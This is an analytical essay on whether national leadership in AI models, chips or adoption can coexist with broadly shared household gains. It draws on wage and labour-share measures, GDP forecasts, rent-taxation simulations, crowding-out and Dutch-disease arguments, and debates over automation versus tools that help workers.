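# National AI leadership and broadly shared economic gains: whether a country can have both

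## Two national goals and how each is measured

Many governments want their country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and they want the technology to make ordinary households better off. Officials and company executives often argue that a country must lead in AI to pay for prosperity at home. Critics reply that the gains from a technology race go mostly to a few firms and their owners, and that the race uses up capital, electricity and political attention that could do more good elsewhere. Similar disputes surrounded steam power, mass production and the internet.

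A country's AI firms could earn an extra $100 billion a year without making a nurse or a driver there better off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's AI firms earn $100 billion from foreign customers. They spend $40 billion on imported chips, and that money leaves the country at once. They pay another $10 billion to domestic builders and power companies and $10 billion to their own staff, which leaves $40 billion of profit. A 20 percent profit tax brings the government $8 billion, or $160 for each of the country's 50 million households. A nurse gains from that revenue only if the government uses it for her pay, services she uses or a tax cut. The other $32 billion of profit belongs to shareholders, some of them abroad.

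Gains can also reach people more slowly. The nurse's pension fund may own some of the AI firms' shares. Engineers and builders spend their wages locally, and a hospital that competes with growing firms for workers may have to raise pay, even though a nurse treats no more patients an hour than before. Shops and hauliers that use AI may cut their costs and then their prices. The driver can gain in all these ways, but his employer may also use AI to replace him. If the AI firms earned their $100 billion at home, part of it came out of other companies' budgets. The country's gain then depends on how much the AI was worth to those customers, which the AI firms' revenue does not measure.

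### Three ways to lead

"AI leadership" can mean a lead in building the most capable models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT), in supplying the chips and computing power that models run on, or in using AI across the economy. Different countries are ahead in each.

American companies lead in AI models. In September 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. The highest-ranked Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.AI, came fifth and sixth. The American lead looks narrower when measured by the number of strong laboratories. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American "frontier champions" with dozens of Chinese contenders.

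Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing. One company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of the chips then go abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. So even within leadership in AI hardware, one country makes the chips and another owns most of the computing capacity, and they earn different incomes from it.

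The United Arab Emirates is ahead in AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share of the country's people aged 15 to 64 who had used a generative AI product at 70.1 percent. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report of Microsoft's update for the following quarter, gave the American share as 33.0 percent, 21st in the world.

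That last measure doesn't capture how much each person uses AI. Microsoft estimates it from anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for factors such as internet access and the market share of different devices, and counts a person who tried a chatbot during the period the same as one who relies on it all day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, an essay adapted from a 2026 book chapter, cites a European Central Bank survey on depth of use among more than five thousand firms in late 2025. About 31 percent used AI moderately and only 7 percent significantly.

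Depth matters because AI is probably a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that keeps improving, like steam power, electricity or computing. Much of the economic gain from such a technology comes from its diffusion, or spread, from its inventors to ordinary firms and workers, who have to reorganise their work around it. The essay calls deployment "fairly independent" of development and concludes that the United States and China, though ahead in models, may not gain the most. That seems possible, but the figures on use show only that a country can have many users without building the best models, not that its economy has gained more.

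The three kinds of lead also earn money in different ways. A country ahead in models or chips may collect rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. Rent usually comes from a position that rivals cannot match. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and a sole supplier can charge more than its costs justify. Leading in use brings little rent, since firms in other countries can buy the same tools. Its gains come mainly as higher output per worker and lower prices. If competition from cheap or free models lowers what model builders can charge, some of their rent becomes savings for users, many of them abroad.

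### Measuring who gains

Gains are broadly shared when real incomes rise for typical households, whether through pay, lower prices, public services or transfers. A higher national average is not enough. Four measures help assess this, but each can mislead if used alone.

The real median wage comes closest to answering the nurse's question. Half of workers earn less than the median wage and half earn more. A real wage is adjusted for consumer prices, so if pay rises 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, the real wage rises by about 2 percent. The measure leaves out people without jobs, which is a serious gap when the worry is that machines will replace workers. If a country's lowest-paid drivers lose their jobs, the median wage goes up without anyone getting a raise.

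The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to owners of capital. The labour share shows whether workers as a group are keeping pace with owners, but it can fall while workers get richer. If national income grows 30 percent and total wages and benefits grow 20 percent, a labour share of 60 percent drops to about 55. It also doesn't show how income is divided among workers, because it counts both an AI researcher's multimillion-dollar salary and a nurse's salary as labour income.

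Household income after taxes and transfers accounts for things that the labour share and the median wage miss, such as child benefits, pensions, and the taxes that pay for them. It usually leaves out free government services, so a country that spends its AI revenue on hospitals can look less generous than one that gives households cash.

"Real" figures already adjust for consumer prices, but prices are worth examining separately because lower prices can benefit people whose pay has not changed. Higher prices can also take gains away, for example if data centres push up electricity bills. A price index is based on an average basket of goods, but a household that spends half its income on housing gets little from cheaper software.

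A hypothetical country of five households, each with one worker, shows how far these measures can diverge. The workers earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The household of the $50,000 worker also owns the country's only AI firm and receives $100,000 a year in profit. Total income is $300,000, an average of $60,000 per household. An AI boom then adds $30,000 to total income, raising the average 10 percent to $66,000. The effect on the middle worker, who earns $40,000, depends on the form the extra money takes and on what the government does with it.

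| Where the extra $30,000 goes | Average income | Median pay | Labour share | What the middle household can buy, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $60,000 | $40,000 | 67% | $40,000 |
| To the owner, as profit | $66,000 | $40,000 | 61% | $40,000 |
| To the owner, as salary | $66,000 | $40,000 | 70% | $40,000 |
| As profit, with $10,000 taxed and split equally among the five | $66,000 | $40,000 | 61% | $42,000 |
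| As profit, while AI lowers consumer prices by 5 percent | $66,000 | $40,000 | 61% | $42,100 |

Average income rises by 10 percent in every case, and median pay in dollars does not change. The labour share rises in the salary case, where the middle household gains nothing, and falls in the tax and price cases, where that household gains about 5 percent. A politician could therefore use accurate figures to call the boom either a success or a failure.

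Forecasts of AI's effect on a country's economy mostly concern total output. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers collected nine estimates of AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. They range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Even if economists agreed on a figure, it would settle only the second column of the table.

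### How the goals could be related

The two goals may support each other. A lead can bring in income that a country then spreads through pay and taxes. Sharing the gains can also support the lead, because people who do not expect to gain may block what it requires. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, worries about living costs and lost jobs have led some American state governments, under both parties, to push back against new data centres.

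The goals may also conflict. Data centres compete with other users for electricity and construction workers, and a government intent on leading in AI may hesitate to tax or regulate its AI firms. If a country taxed those firms heavily to pay for wider benefits, they might invest less or move away.

The two goals may also have little to do with each other. Wage bargaining, schools, housing policy and the tax system could decide how typical households fare whether or not the country has a leading AI company. This possibility is easy to overlook when both goals share a cause. For example, excellent universities may give a country both strong laboratories and well-paid workers, and an observer could wrongly credit the laboratories for the workers' pay.

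Whether a country can have both may depend on which of the three kinds of leadership it has. Wide use of AI is itself a step toward lower prices and higher output in ordinary firms, so it should be easier to combine with broadly shared gains than a lead in models, whose direct income goes to a handful of companies. This is an expectation, though, and wide use could also lead employers to replace workers quickly.

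A lead left workers worse off if they would have had more without it. Judging its effect therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened in the same country without the lead, which nobody can observe. If typical pay rises 5 percent over ten years in the leading country and 15 percent in a follower, the lead still helped the leader's workers if they would otherwise have gained only 2 percent. The follower may have gained more because it started out poorer and grew by copying. Equally, if the leader's pay rises 20 percent but would have risen as much with imported technology, the lead did not raise pay.

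The value of leading in AI is smaller than the value of AI itself, which both sides of the argument tend to miss. If the United States had no leading laboratories, its firms would buy access from foreign companies or run Chinese models that anyone can download. The country would lose the rent, the tax on it and some highly paid jobs, but it could keep much of the benefit of using the technology as long as foreign suppliers kept selling at a reasonable price. That condition matters a great deal, since Washington and Beijing already restrict exports of chips and minerals to put pressure on each other. Most GDP forecasts estimate the value of AI as a whole. The 7 percent that the Council of Economic Advisers quotes from the bank Goldman Sachs, for instance, is an estimate for the whole world and doesn't show how much more the leading country gets.

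Comparisons between groups of countries can mislead in the same way. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown by an average of 2.5 percent since late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7 group of rich democracies. It finds this unsurprising given the members' "forward-looking view" of technology. But Japan belongs to both groups, and Qatar, another Pax Silica member, exports natural gas. The gap could have many causes, and a shared outlook on AI is one of the harder ones to test.

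History offers better material, because some countries led in earlier technologies while similar countries followed, and enough time has passed to see what became of pay in each. Four questions help to sort the evidence from any such case:

1. Did the country lead, and in what?
2. Did its national income pull ahead of the followers'?
3. Did typical pay rise, and how soon?
4. What spread the gains, and did that weaken the lead?

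The second question tests whether the lead produced extra gains to share. If other countries catch up within a few years, being first with a technology adds little to a country's income. The third question includes timing because general-purpose technologies produce gains slowly. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. A nurse who is 45 when the investment begins may retire before it raises her pay, and an average over the whole period would hide that.

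The fourth question is the hardest because it is difficult to tell how much of a leading firm's profit is rent, meaning income beyond what the firm needs to stay in business. If the profit were pure rent, a government could tax and share much of it without weakening the country's lead. But investors may fund a dozen risky laboratories only because the one that succeeds will earn enormous profits. Profit that looks like rent afterward may therefore be what persuaded them to invest, and a government that taxes too much of it may find fewer investors the next time. The amount it can tax without deterring them depends on how much profit they needed to expect, which firms have an incentive to overstate.

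## The argument that a country must lead in AI to pay for prosperity

People who want their country to lead in AI usually promise that the public will share the rewards. That promise rests on four premises:

1. Leading in AI brings a country more national income than following would.
2. The extra income stays in the country.
3. The government can tax that income or own part of what produces it.
4. Politicians will then choose to share it.

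Most advocates argue mainly for the first premise and treat the others as if they followed from it. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", a term that covers models, chips and use, will "reap broad economic and military benefits". In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would bring a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the gap that opened when some countries industrialised and others did not.

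OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has become less confident that American leadership in AI will spread the benefits widely. Its economic blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), called AI a race "America can and must win". It described a "flywheel" in which the more the United States leads development, the more widely people will use and trust AI, and the more of them will benefit. That October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "ensures" AI will benefit as many people as possible. But in April 2026 its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* warned that AI could widen inequality "without thoughtful policies", as Rachel Sim reported for the technology news site DIGIT. OpenAI has a stake in the argument, since the blueprint also asks the federal government for purchase commitments and credit support for AI infrastructure.

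In Europe the argument starts from the cost of existing social programs. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission, that Europe would be unable to finance its social model unless productivity grew faster. He expected the European Union's workforce to shrink by close to two million people a year by 2040, so nearly all growth would have to come from higher productivity. European governments already share income widely, so Draghi could largely take the fourth premise for granted. His claim is also weaker than the American one, because growth from using other countries' AI would pay for Europe's pensions and hospitals just as well.

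### Whether leading pays more than following

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise GDP. The Council of Economic Advisers lists nine estimates. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent for the United States over ten years, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 1.5 percent. The consultancies Oxford Economics and McKinsey estimate roughly 2 to 4 percent. PricewaterhouseCoopers gives a range of 1 to 15 percent, and a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45 percent. For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that information technology raised American GDP by about 14 percent.

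None of the nine isolates the extra gain from leading, which is what the first premise needs.

The Council also reports that AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. It likens this to the railroad boom, when investment in track and trains climbed from 0.2 percent of GDP in 1830 to 2.6 percent in 1854. The 1.3 percent is spending on data centres and equipment before any productivity gain, as the Council acknowledges in a footnote. Such spending adds to GDP when it is made, even if the equipment is little used afterwards. The lowest few estimates concern what AI will add once firms use it, so the figure does not rule them out, although the Council suggests that it does.

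The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has a similar weakness. The Great Divergence separated countries that industrialised from countries that did not. Belgium, Germany and the United States all became rich with steam engines, a British invention. The Council itself concludes that AI could significantly raise the GDP of "countries that embrace it", and a country can do that with imported models.

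One entry in the Council's table, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022) by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, does model a rich and a poor country diverging. It treats AI as a new kind of capital, "robots", that substitutes closely for workers. Both countries can buy the same robots, and the only basic difference is that the rich country starts out more productive. Its wages are therefore higher, so each robot that replaces a worker saves more money, and its firms install more of them. When robots improve, the rich country gains more. Investors may also move capital there from the poor country, whose output then falls for a time.

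If robots replace mainly unskilled workers, the poor country may lose permanently, because the goods it exports fall in price. The Council puts the model's long-run gain for the United States at 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and the high figure comes from this case. But the countries in the model diverge because one was already rich. Neither gains an advantage from inventing the robots, so Germany and Japan, which are also rich, would gain too.

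Inventors may not earn much from their inventions. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates how much American innovators kept in Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm earns from an innovation until rivals catch up. When an innovation cuts costs, a firm without close rivals can keep its prices up and pocket the saving, while competition forces prices down and passes the saving to customers. Nordhaus therefore inferred the innovators' share from productivity, prices and profits in US nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001.

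He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the saving, and that this profit then fell by about 20 percent a year. An innovation that saved $100 every year would earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while customers continued to benefit. Over the life of their innovations, innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value to society.

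Nordhaus compared innovators with their customers, most of whom were American, so his study does not directly measure what a country gains by leading. But it can be used to roughly estimate the cost of following. If AI is worth 10 percent of GDP to a country's users and foreign suppliers keep 2 percent of that value, following costs the country 0.2 percent of GDP.

Frontier AI may not fit an average taken across all kinds of innovation over fifty years. Few firms can afford to train the best models, which should help those firms keep more of the value. But the Council reports that the price of AI output is falling at least ninefold a year, so customers are already getting a good part of the savings.

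Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, which put computers to wider use. Ding credits American success partly to training large numbers of ordinary engineers, which he considers more important than having the best scientists.

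His theory is based on a handful of cases and concerns national productivity and power, so it does not show what happens to pay. But OpenAI's own historical example supports him. In its blueprint, OpenAI recounts that Europeans invented the car and Americans built the world's leading car industry through mass production, roads and favourable rules. This example supports learning to make and use a technology widely, even if somebody else invented it.

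The value of a lead also depends on how far behind other countries are and how fast economies are growing. The Council quotes a Microsoft estimate that Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the best American models. If an economy grows 2 percent a year, being 11 months behind costs it less than 2 percent of output.

A lead matters more if AI can do everything human workers do. The Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output would then grow 45 percent a year. At that rate, an economy 11 months ahead would be about 40 percent larger than its follower. The first premise is most persuasive in that scenario, but the Council largely leaves the scenario out of its analysis. At ordinary growth rates, and as long as foreign suppliers keep selling, a lead in models seems to be worth a modest premium, and wide use of AI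 is worth far more.

### Keeping the income and taxing it

The premium would be larger if rivals could not catch up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that the owners of AI collect a large rent indefinitely and examines how much it matters where they live.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods. Every payment one of them makes is received by another, so no money appears or disappears. Businesses combine workers with robots for routine work, and the more skilled half of the workforce with AI for cognitive work. Machines then take over nearly all tasks on a schedule that Wossnig sets in advance. The AI's owner collects a quarter of the value added by cognitive work as rent, about 13 percent of national output in every period.

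He then models this economy with a foreign owner, which he likens to Britain's position, and with a domestic owner, which he likens to that of the United States.

If the AI's owner is foreign, businesses pay the rent abroad as a licence fee, which they deduct before calculating their taxable profit. A firm that has £100 left after its other costs and pays £40 for its AI licence owes corporate tax on only £60. In the simulation there is little other profit to tax, because competition drives the return on robots and computers towards zero. A wealth tax on residents doesn't reach the rent either, since the owner and the intellectual property are both abroad. The owner spends the rent on shares in domestic businesses and ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital.

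With a domestic owner, the rent stays in the country and goes to households in proportion to the shares they hold, so inequality is higher than in the importing country. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 if all households own the same amount to 1 if one household owns everything, is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. The richest tenth hold about 47 percent of wealth instead of 44, while the richest 1 percent hold about 17 percent in both countries. The importing country looks more equal partly because the person collecting the rent lives abroad and isn't counted in its statistics, which doesn't make its own households any better off.

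Wossnig then adds a 5 percent wealth tax in the country that owns its AI. The tax reaches the rent because the owners are residents. It brings inequality back down to about the level of the importing country, while the owning country still keeps income that the importing country sends abroad.

This is the best argument for leading in AI. Both countries use the same technology, but only the one that owns its AI can tax the rent through familiar taxes on its own residents. Without the wealth tax, though, that country is the more unequal of the two, and the 5 percent rate is several times that of Norway, one of the few countries that still tax wealth.

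The simulation supports the second and third premises if its assumptions hold, chiefly that the rent exists and lasts. Wossnig chose the size of the rent, drawing on research into how far powerful firms' prices exceed their costs, and he acknowledges that the leading laboratories still lose money. When he lets competition from other models, including free Chinese ones, push prices down, the rent shrinks and foreign ownership falls towards zero, but there is also less to tax. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators' profits fell by a fifth each year is a good reason to take that version seriously.

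Other assumptions affect the size of the results more than their direction. The 70 percent figure assumes that the foreign owner reinvests all its rent in the country. If it took the rent home as goods instead, it would end up owning none of the capital, though the country would invest and produce less. The wealth tax is also unusually easy to collect, because the government can accept shares as payment without pushing down their price. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, without a separate AI rent, a 1 percent tax cut the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.19. That is hard to reconcile with the modest effect of a 5 percent tax here, so it would be unwise to rely on the size of either result.

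The simulation also measures wealth inequality rather than a typical household's income, and Wossnig largely ignores how consumers would gain if AI made goods cheaper. He shows that a government has more to tax when AI's owners live in its country, but not that its nurses and drivers end up better off than those in the importing country.

Countries that import AI can also tax it. In the simulation, a 10 percent levy on the value of AI services sold in the country raises revenue equal to 3.7 percent of output and limits the foreign owner's share of the capital to about half. A 30 percent tax on licence fees leaving the country, with the revenue divided equally among residents, raises slightly more and limits the foreign share to about 40 percent. The owner can avoid some of this tax by booking its income in a low-tax country. A larger obstacle is that the United States treats such levies as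 discrimination against its companies. Wossnig notes that Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar levy under American pressure. Part of the advantage of owning AI at home may therefore come from having a government strong enough to stop other countries from taxing it.

The United States fits the home-owned case only roughly. The Council counts among the achievements of American trade policy a promise by the United Arab Emirates to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, with AI as a key sector. That money may pay for data centres that would not otherwise exist, but the profit on it will belong to the Emirates.

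American law also limits how much tax the government collects while the boom lasts. The Council reports that a 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of data centre equipment in the year they buy it. A company with $10 billion of profit before this deduction could buy $10 billion of equipment and owe no federal income tax on that profit for the year. The government collects some of the money later, because the company can't deduct the same equipment again, but the delay grows as long as the company keeps increasing its purchases. The law may well help the country lead in AI, but it also delays the tax revenue from leading.

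### Who decides to share

Wossnig can add a wealth tax in a model by changing a setting, but a government needs a majority to vote for one. A country that leads in AI earns the rent whether or not it passes such a tax, so leading gives it the means to share the gains but does not ensure that it will.

The Action Plan describes workers as central to AI policy and sets out extensive plans for retraining them. But it omits pay and other legal issues that arise when employers use AI, according to lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government for *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025). Retraining may help a driver who loses his job find another, but it doesn't entitle him to a share of an AI company's profits.

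OpenAI's later proposals go further. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its April 2026 paper, includes shifting taxes towards capital, turning productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours, and creating a public wealth fund. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and reasonably leaves the choice among them to the democratic process, so the fourth premise is still a hope.

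The gains might spread through the job market without any such decision. The Council argues that AI could increase employment if it makes workers much more productive, firms pass the savings on as lower prices, and customers then buy enough extra to outweigh the fall in labour needed for each product. For example, if AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns, firms need more accountants only if customers want more than twice as many. The Council points to radiologists, whose employment is at a historic high although forecasters once expected AI to replace them.

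However, more jobs don't necessarily mean higher pay. Nor does any of the three conditions require the AI to come from a domestic company. For example, a Spanish hospital could hire more radiologists while using American software. This route to shared gains depends on using AI well, so it does little to support the claim that a country must lead in building AI.

*OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, published in the magazine *Noema*, argues that the creation of wealth is separating from jobs and income, so most of the gains will go to those who "own the robots". If that is right, broad prosperity depends almost entirely on taxes and ownership, and therefore on the fourth premise.

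A lead could also make it harder to decide to share the gains. Some economists argue that leading countries need unequal rewards to keep innovating. If they are right, sharing would reduce the lead. Wossnig also leaves out lobbying and the threat to move abroad, both of which owners have more reason to use as the rent grows.

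## The argument that concentrated gains crowd out wider benefit

Critics describe four ways a lead in AI could leave typical households worse off. AI companies could bid up the price of electricity, capital and skilled labour for everyone else. They could focus on replacing workers instead of making them more valuable. A few companies could keep prices and profits high. And their wealth could give them enough influence to stop a government from sharing the gains.

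All four are kinds of crowding out, in which one activity grows by taking capital, workers, energy or political support from another. Not all of them require a country to lead in AI. A country that imports its AI avoids much of the competition for electricians, for example, but its office workers can still lose their jobs to foreign software.

### Competition for power, capital and workers

Jennifer Harris, a former Biden administration official, argued in her *New York Times* essay *The Generational Force Hollowing Out the Economy* (2026) that AI is partly to blame for weakness in the rest of the American economy because it is taking too much of the country's land, talent, building materials and money. She expects spending on AI to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

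Construction is the simplest case. An electrician wiring a data centre can't wire a block of flats on the same day, and contractors have good reason to prefer the data centre. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarised research by Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, who found that contractors' gross margins on data centres are more than twice those on projects outside the technology industry. They also found that AI companies' heavy borrowing raises interest rates for other firms.

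Rindels and Mericle nevertheless think claims of severe crowding out are exaggerated. They put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP, and estimated that it had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points. These higher costs may have reduced other investment by about $10 billion. That figure leaves out building projects that lost workers to data centres, so the total reduction is probably larger.

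Not all crowding out is harmful. The American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* called Harris's essay "fundamentally misguided". If data centres outbid housebuilders for electricians because customers value AI more than the houses, moving the electricians to data centres makes the country richer and raises their pay.

This defence is weaker if companies are overspending to beat each other. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, so firms invest more than the benefit to society justifies. Suppose five firms each spend $20 billion for an equal chance at $100 billion of revenue. Each breaks even on average, but if one of them could have served the market equally well alone, the country has wasted the other $80 billion.

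Weak investment outside AI doesn't prove Harris right, because tariffs or nervous customers could also cause it. Prices help distinguish these explanations. Housebuilding falls both when data centres take electricians away from housebuilders and when people stop ordering houses, but only the first pushes up electricians' pay. On the Goldman Sachs figures, Harris has a reasonable case about construction but a poor one about capital, since borrowing costs have hardly moved.

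### Dutch disease

A boom in one export industry can hurt other exporters by pushing up wages and the exchange rate. Economists call this "Dutch disease", after the effect of natural gas on manufacturing in the Netherlands. Corden and Neary set out the standard model in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982) and noted that it applies equally to booms in advanced technology.

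Corden and Neary's model economy has a booming export industry, a manufacturing industry and services that nobody can import, such as haircuts. World markets set the prices of the export and of manufactured goods, while local demand sets the price of services. When the booming industry becomes more productive, it offers higher wages and draws workers away from the other two, which Corden and Neary call the resource movement effect. The country also spends part of its new income on services, so their prices rise and service firms compete harder for workers, which is the spending effect. Manufacturers have to match the higher wages but can't raise their prices, so they shrink. Outside the model, a stronger currency often causes much of the decline in manufacturing. Foreign buyers need the country's currency to pay for the booming export, and their demand raises its value, which makes the country's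 other exports more expensive abroad.

Workers may gain or lose, depending on how much of their income they spend on services. Suppose wages rise 4 percent and service prices 6 percent, while the prices of goods stay the same. If a worker spends half her income on services, her cost of living rises 3 percent, so her real wage goes up by about 1 percent. If another spends four-fifths of his income on services, his cost of living rises 4.8 percent, leaving him slightly worse off. It is therefore hard to tell from a shrinking manufacturing sector whether real wages have risen or fallen.

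The American AI boom has so far been mainly an investment boom, so it only partly fits the model. A gas boom brings in money from abroad, whereas a data centre boom sends much of the money abroad to pay for equipment. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of America's high-tech equipment is imported, mostly from East Asia. After similar investment surges between 1993 and 2019, the country's external deficit, roughly the gap between what it pays foreigners and what it earns from them, widened by about 0.2 percent of GDP. Making chips in Taiwan doesn't draw workers away from American factories, which limits the resource movement effect. The spending effect may still arrive early if foreign investors push up the dollar by buying shares in American AI companies. Taiwan fits the model more closely because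 it exports the chips and its industries outside technology are weak.

Research on resource exporters is mixed. *Dutch disease dynamics reconsidered*, a study of Norway, found that more oil activity raised productivity in most other industries. Research on Australia described by GlobalDev, a development economics blog, found that resource booms brought no lasting gain in output. Any damage from an AI boom may therefore depend on how much the boom helps other industries. Cheap, useful AI could easily raise a furniture factory's productivity by more than the boom raises its costs, but the factory would also get that benefit from imported AI.

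### Tools that replace workers and tools that need them

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) are more concerned with what companies build than with how much money goes into AI. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technical change into five kinds and conclude that only the creation of new tasks is clearly pro-worker.

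| Kind of change | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do the same tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation: machines take over tasks | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
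| New tasks: work appears that needs new expertise | Electricians learn to install fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling: less trained workers take on experts' tasks | With a pulse oximeter, a technician can measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |

As with the accountants and their tax returns, a better tool doesn't guarantee electricians better pay, because customers may not want much more wiring.

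New tasks have historically offset much of the effect of automation. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. Acemoglu and colleagues believe the balance has since shifted towards automation, and that AI could shift it further. AI could guide an untrained person with a screwdriver through an aircraft repair, or help an experienced aircraft mechanic learn to service spacecraft. An airline might welcome the first tool, but that tool would destroy the value of the mechanic's training.

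Economists give several reasons why companies might automate too much. The most precise concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a technician $50 an hour, her next-best job pays $40, and a machine can do her work for $45. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off.

Managers may also automate to weaken a union. Acemoglu and colleagues blame AI developers' business models built around selling automation, and an ideology that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. They acknowledge that their evidence on where the investment goes is anecdotal. They expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a collaborator doesn't have to be nearly flawless to be useful. That argument weakens as models become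 more reliable.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds a paradox in their definition. Expertise pays well partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes those abilities less valuable. Schools had the same effect on literacy, which earned people a premium that shrank as everyone else learned to read, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

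The definition can be met, because demand for a skill can grow faster than its supply. Data science hardly existed as an occupation before 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. But the comparison with schooling is hard to rebut. A government that judged technology by whether it kept expertise valuable would tend to protect today's experts from people who want to join them.

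The category of new tasks is also less clear than it appears in the table. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues treat these jobs as closer to more of the same work than to new work, because they require little scarce expertise. If work counts as new only when it needs scarce expertise, then new work is good for workers largely by definition.

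Gans also asks what harm the market has failed to price, as it did with pollution from fossil fuels. The technician example is a fair answer, but it justifies intervention only where workers earn such premiums. It is much harder to use a tax to correct an ideology among computer scientists.

Even so, the idea of steering AI has wide support. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and more than 180 other economists and AI researchers released a statement, announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) and reprinted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing both large-scale job losses and "major gains in living standards". It calls for incentives and institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

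The statement does not mention a race between countries or predict that a few firms will take the gains. Ajay Agrawal, one of its organisers, said separately that wealth could become concentrated, but that this was not predetermined. The laureates' support is therefore evidence that they are seriously concerned about AI's direction, but not that they think a national lead crowds out wider benefit.

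John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be steering before they knew what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that the pursuit of AGI is already an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

Employment figures alone can't show whether concentrated gains crowd out wider benefit, because displaced workers may find worse jobs. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the labour share should fall most in the industries that use AI most, and few new, well-paid specialties should appear for the people it displaces. Countries that import AI would see the same pattern, so a country would not protect its workers by giving up its lead in models, and it might lose some influence over what the laboratories build.

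### Whether a few firms can keep the gains

Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns in Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the benefits of the investment boom may be narrow if a handful of established firms collect the rents. A winner-take-all market could also reduce the variety of research and so slow later growth. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, fears that AI will enrich a small technology elite and increase inequality, as Gioino reported in *AI will make the ‘tech bro’ class even richer* (2026).

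Competition among American laboratories and from free Chinese models may prevent much of this. AI prices are already falling fast, and Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the gains from their innovations also suggests that customers will get most of the benefit.

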